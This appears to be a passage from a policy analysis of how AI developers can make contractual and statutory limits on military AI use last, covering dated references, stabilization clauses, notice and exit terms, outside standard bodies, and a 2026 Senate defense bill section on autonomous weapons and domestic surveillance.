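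Publicity does not always stop a company from weakening a promise. Anthropic publicly explained in February why it was giving up its promise to pause unilaterally, and the criticism did not change its decision. California's fine adds little pressure. If releasing a model three weeks early is worth $30 million, a developer certain to pay the $1 million maximum for one violation still gains $29 million. A 10 percent chance of a $600 million EU fine has an expected cost of $60 million, so the same breach would lose money on average. Developers would also gain less from rewriting their frameworks in the EU, where signatories of the Code have agreed to keep theirs state of the art.

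A legal duty to keep promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer whose framework promises four weeks of testing must either break that promise or explain publicly why it wants a shorter test. If the framework had promised only "appropriate outside testing", the developer could test for a week without revising it, and the attorney general would have to prove that a week was not appropriate.

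## Ways to protect a standard against later change

A developer that wants a limit to last has to prevent the other party from changing the standard the limit depends on, or at least discourage changes. The contract can fix the standard's wording, require the other party to pay for changes, or let the developer end the contract if the standard changes. The parties can also give an outside body control of the standard, and Congress can write it into a statute that covers every supplier.

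### Copying the text or citing it by date

Suppose a contract reads, "The Department may not use the System for X where Department policy forbids X." On 1 March 2026 the policy forbids X unless two senior officials approve it, and the deputy secretary can waive their approval in an emergency. The developer could cite the policy by date:

> The Department may not use the System for X in any case where its policy, as it stood on 1 March 2026, forbids X. No later amendment, replacement or withdrawal of the policy changes this limit.

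Or it could copy the part it cares about into the contract:

> The Department may not use the System for X unless both officials listed in Annex A have approved that use in writing. This limit applies regardless of Department policy.

The last sentence of each draft matters as much as the date or the copied words. A date alone may do no more than identify the document, and OpenAI's reference to the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 has this weakness.

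| What happens | Original clause | Cited by date | Copied into the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department stops requiring approval | The limit lapses | X still needs approval | X still needs approval |
| The department bans X completely | The contract bans X too | The contract allows X with approval | The contract allows X with approval |
| The deputy secretary waives approval in an emergency | X may go ahead | X may go ahead, because the old policy included the waiver | X may not go ahead |
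| The department abolishes one official's post | The new policy decides | Nobody can be sure who must approve | The same, unless the annex names a successor |

Citing a policy by date brings in all of it, including its exceptions. Copying the policy's text lets the developer leave out the waiver, though the department will notice the omission and probably bargain over it. Neither method clarifies a vague word such as "appropriate".

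The developer could deal with the second row by adding "or its current policy, where that is stricter." But revisions usually loosen some rules and tighten others. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 dropped a rule on lost communications and added a review for modified weapons, so the parties would have to compare the versions rule by rule. The contract should also give the limit priority over any general permission, as Winstar's contract did for its accounting treatment.

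A contract can include a dated reference, which ties a commitment to a standard as it stood on a particular date. The satellite company Hughes won damages from NASA with such a reference, but it did not get its shuttle launches. Damages may be less useful to an AI developer, which may not be able to prove a loss worth claiming.

### Stabilization clauses

Howard and Versweyveld report that the experts they consulted could not recall seeing a clause that froze the law in a US procurement contract. These stabilization clauses are much more common where a foreign company invests in a mine or an oil field. They protect the company if the state raises taxes or tightens the rules after the company has paid for a site it cannot move.

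Some of these clauses freeze the law as it stood at signing. Others let the state change the law but require it to restore the company's financial position. If a new pollution rule cost the company $15 million a year, a freezing clause would exempt the company, while a compensating clause would require it to comply and the state to compensate it for the $15 million, perhaps by lowering royalties.

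Arbitrators have enforced freezing clauses, but companies have not always got the result they hoped for. *Texaco v. Libya* (1977) concerned two American oil companies whose concessions Libya had promised not to alter without their consent. Libya nationalized the concessions in 1973 and 1974. The sole arbitrator, René-Jean Dupuy, held that a state can use its sovereignty to bind itself, and he ordered Libya to restore the concessions. Libya, which had refused to take part in the case, never did so, and the companies settled for $152 million worth of crude oil.

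*Kuwait v. Aminoil* (1982) concerned a 60-year concession that barred the ruler from annulling it by legislation. Kuwait nationalized Aminoil's business in 1977, and most of the tribunal found that the clause did not prevent this. The majority reasoned that a state could promise not to nationalize, but that so serious a promise had to be stated expressly and would normally cover a fairly short period. Kuwait still owed Aminoil about $180 million. One arbitrator, Gerald Fitzmaurice, thought the clause plainly covered nationalization. The majority's approach is close to the American rule that a government gives up a sovereign power only in unmistakable terms. It suggests that a freeze on weapons rules should name those rules and have an end date.

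The main objection to stabilization clauses is that they let one government bind the next. Voters may elect a party that promises cleaner water, but the new government must then exempt the largest polluter or pay it. Compensating clauses are milder, but a poor country may still drop a law because it cannot afford the compensation. In 2003 Amnesty International raised this objection to the agreements for an oil pipeline from Azerbaijan to Turkey. The companies responded with a formal undertaking that limited their right to claim compensation for new human rights and environmental laws.

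The objection is weaker for an AI contract that freezes a safety limit, because elected officials could still change military policy for everything except one product. But they would have a fair complaint if the military depended on that product and the freeze lasted for decades.

A compensating clause fits AI contracts badly, because a developer usually loses no money when a department loosens its rules. The parties could agree on a fixed payment instead. In the earlier cost model, the forbidden use is worth 100 and rewriting the policy costs 10, so the payment would have to exceed 90 to remove the gain from one use, and 490 to remove the gain from five. American courts enforce a sum agreed in advance only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a penalty. A developer with no measurable loss would struggle to defend a payment large enough to be a deterrent. The department might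 also come to see the payment as a fee for permission.

### Notice, consent and a right to leave

In *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a former CIA lawyer proposes red lines that set out a procedure, letting the company review new kinds of use and withdraw its product from the bad ones. The lawyer points out that a user does not breach a "lawful purposes" clause by doing something that is only arguably illegal, and that courts have decided so few national security cases that very little is clearly illegal. The lawyer's second choice is to require that people take a meaningful part in the decisions of autonomous weapons.

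A notice term requires the department to tell the developer before it changes the standard. Texas courts upheld Halliburton's arbitration program partly because the company had to give employees ten days' notice before ending it. A consent term keeps the old standard in force for the developer's product until the developer agrees to the change. OpenAI's exclusion of the intelligence agencies, if the contract contains it, is a consent term because the NSA cannot use the models without a new agreement. An exit term lets the developer stop supplying the product, either completely or for the disputed use.

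The trigger for these terms is the hardest part to draft. If the department has to give notice only when it amends its policy, it does not have to report an approval or a waiver under the existing policy. A new legal opinion, like the one behind the bulk collection of phone records, would not require notice either. The lawyer's trigger, a new kind of use, would cover all these cases. But the department would still decide first whether a use was new, and the developer would need staff with clearances to examine it.

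A term that only requires notice of changes still has some value, since the developer can object before anyone acts on a change. But if the change is secret, the developer's cleared staff cannot tell the public and may not be allowed to tell their own colleagues.

A right to leave protects a standard only to the extent that the developer is willing to use it. The department can buy from someone else, or it can punish the developer, as it did Anthropic. A right to withdraw a model from one mission also conflicts with President Trump's June memorandum, under which no company should be able to block an AI system that a mission depends on. A right not to renew probably doesn't conflict with the memorandum, and the department could more easily accept a long transition in which the old limit stays in force. The developer could not leave quickly, but the department could not use the model for X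 while it looked for a replacement.

### A standard kept by an outside body

The parties can also tie the limit to a text that an outside body writes. This works well when that body has no stake in the result and many people can check its work. The history of LIBOR, an interest rate that lenders around the world used in their contracts, shows what can go wrong.

Each day a group of large banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow from one another, and an average of those estimates set LIBOR. Borrowers and lenders could treat it as a fact that neither of them controlled. But the banks also held investments whose value moved with the rate, and some of them submitted false estimates. Barclays paid about $450 million to American and British authorities in 2012. Banks were also making fewer of the loans whose interest rates LIBOR was supposed to measure. Regulators ended the main dollar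 rates in 2023, and Congress had to pass a law supplying a replacement rate for contracts that had no workable substitute.

An expert body that sets an AI standard would have trouble staying independent, because most people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them or the governments that buy them. The standard could also become outdated, since committees often take years to agree and developers release new models every few months. A contract can reduce the second problem by keeping the last published text in force if the body dissolves or stops updating it.

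The International Committee of the Red Cross could set the standard for autonomous weapons. In 2021 it recommended that states prohibit those that target people. The Pentagon would almost certainly refuse to let a Geneva organization set its limits, for much the same reason it refused to let Anthropic. It might more readily accept a panel of three experts, with each side choosing one and those two choosing the third. The panel would decide only whether a use fell within the agreed limit. But the experts would need security clearances, which the government controls. Unless the contract named cleared experts in advance, the Pentagon could delay the panel or influence who sat on it.

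### The Senate's 2026 provisions

A statute would apply to every supplier, so the department could not avoid it by switching developers. When Google signed its Pentagon deal in April, Congress was still far from passing rules on military AI, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved such rules in its draft of the annual defense bill. The vote was 18–9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

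Liang traces most of the text to a bill that two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier. The text also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which is more favorable to autonomous weapons than its origins might suggest. Section 1647, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), makes it department policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" while providing appropriate human oversight.

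The section would write a version of Directive 3000.09's review into law. Officials would have to check a weapon before formal development and again before fielding it. Each approval would last three years, and previously exempt weapons could need a review. The department would also have to record failures and near misses. Its operational testing office would make sure weapons work under realistic conditions, although Liang notes that the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

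Liang describes this as codifying the existing review, but the bill would weaken an important approval requirement. The directive requires three senior officials to approve a weapon at each stage. Under section 1647, one under secretary or somebody the secretary of defense chooses could give approval after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The department could keep its stricter rule, but the statute would not require it to.

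Section 1647 also prohibits three uses of AI.

| Prohibited use | What narrows the prohibition |
|---|---|
| Deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Another statute could permit it |
| Monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the United States, or analyzing information about them | Activities "in accordance with applicable provisions of law" are exempt |
| Lethal force by an autonomous weapon without "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The bill sorts systems into two levels of risk but does not specify what a person must do |

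Axios reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants a firmer rule for the third, a "five-second rule", because a person with less time may simply approve whatever the machine proposes. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a New Yorker report that users of the Maven system needed four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it. A minimum time would not guarantee good judgment, but an investigator could check from the system's records whether it was met.

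The surveillance prohibition usefully covers "querying" data as well as collecting it, applies wherever the data came from, and protects foreign students as well as citizens. In the earlier example, the Army could not defend its search for phones at an Ohio mosque by arguing that it had bought the data or that searching is not surveillance. But it could argue that the search was lawful and therefore exempt. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the provision as a ban on monitoring people in the United States, but because of the exemption, it would mostly ban monitoring that is already illegal.

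The surveillance ban may be even narrower than that, because a later paragraph limits the section's "requirements" to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, which would exclude an analyst's search tool. A court might hold that the ban is not a "requirement", since it would otherwise apply to almost nothing, but the drafters could easily have avoided the question.

Section 1647 contains no express waiver, but a paragraph on interpretation provides that nothing in the section prevents the lawful use of military capabilities, or the rapid deployment of AI "in a national security crisis", a conflict or a war. For those situations, this could be broader than a waiver. The directive requires the deputy secretary to take responsibility for waiving the review, whereas the bill doesn't require anyone to declare a crisis or tell Congress about it.

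It is also unclear who could enforce the section. The former CIA lawyer doubts that courts would hear many challenges to military AI, because a plaintiff must show a personal injury and judges often leave questions about war to the other branches. A developer with a contract would be in a better position, because it could treat a violation of the statute as a breach.

Other senators proposed separate bills. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office proposes to prohibit three military uses of AI, including launching nuclear weapons. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a human commander the final say over autonomous weapons and prohibit some uses of AI in mass surveillance, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*. Liang found the committee's text less specific on domestic surveillance than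 the other Democratic proposals.

### What became of the bill

The House passed its own defense bill in July by 216–212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Two changed votes would have defeated it. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, ARI complained that the House draft had updated policies on autonomous weapons without strengthening human control over them.

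The Senate version moved slowly. Senate leaders withdrew a motion to take it up on July 23 (BillTrack50, 2026) and made another on July 27 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's. A week later, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress) still urged Congress to include strong limits.

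No final version appears to have become law by early December 2026. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and they could change or drop the Senate's AI provisions in the process. If they don't finish before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the next Congress will have to start again with a new bill.

### Repealing a statute and amending a directive

The deputy secretary of defense can amend Directive 3000.09 with a signature. If section 1647 became law, repealing it would take another act of Congress, which usually requires 60 senators to vote to end debate. In the earlier model, the difficulty of these two changes is 10 and 400, respectively.

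The gap may be smaller in practice. Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year, and a repeal can be one line among hundreds of provisions that members want for other reasons. The 2027 Senate bill would rewrite an AI provision that Congress passed the year before. By its own terms, Section 1647 is also "temporary in nature" until the technology matures. It has no expiry date, but those words would help anyone who wanted to repeal it.

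The difficulty of repealing a statute protects only what Congress writes into it. Section 1653 of the same bill orders the secretary to issue regulations that keep people responsible for the use of force. Weapons would have to be consistent with Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", so the department could change part of this legal duty by issuing a new directive, which would be no harder than it is now.

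The section could nevertheless strengthen OpenAI's contract, which restricts autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or policy "requires human control". The section describes the directive as requiring that people in the chain of command "may exercise control" over a weapon, a phrase the directive doesn't use. OpenAI could argue that the law then required human control. The department could answer that being able to take control is different from being required to take it.

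Congress could replace "any successor directive" with the date of the 2023 version, but the military would then need a new law to update its testing rules. A better fix would let the secretary replace the directive only with rules that are at least as protective. California's AI law already sets a similar minimum for federal reporting rules.
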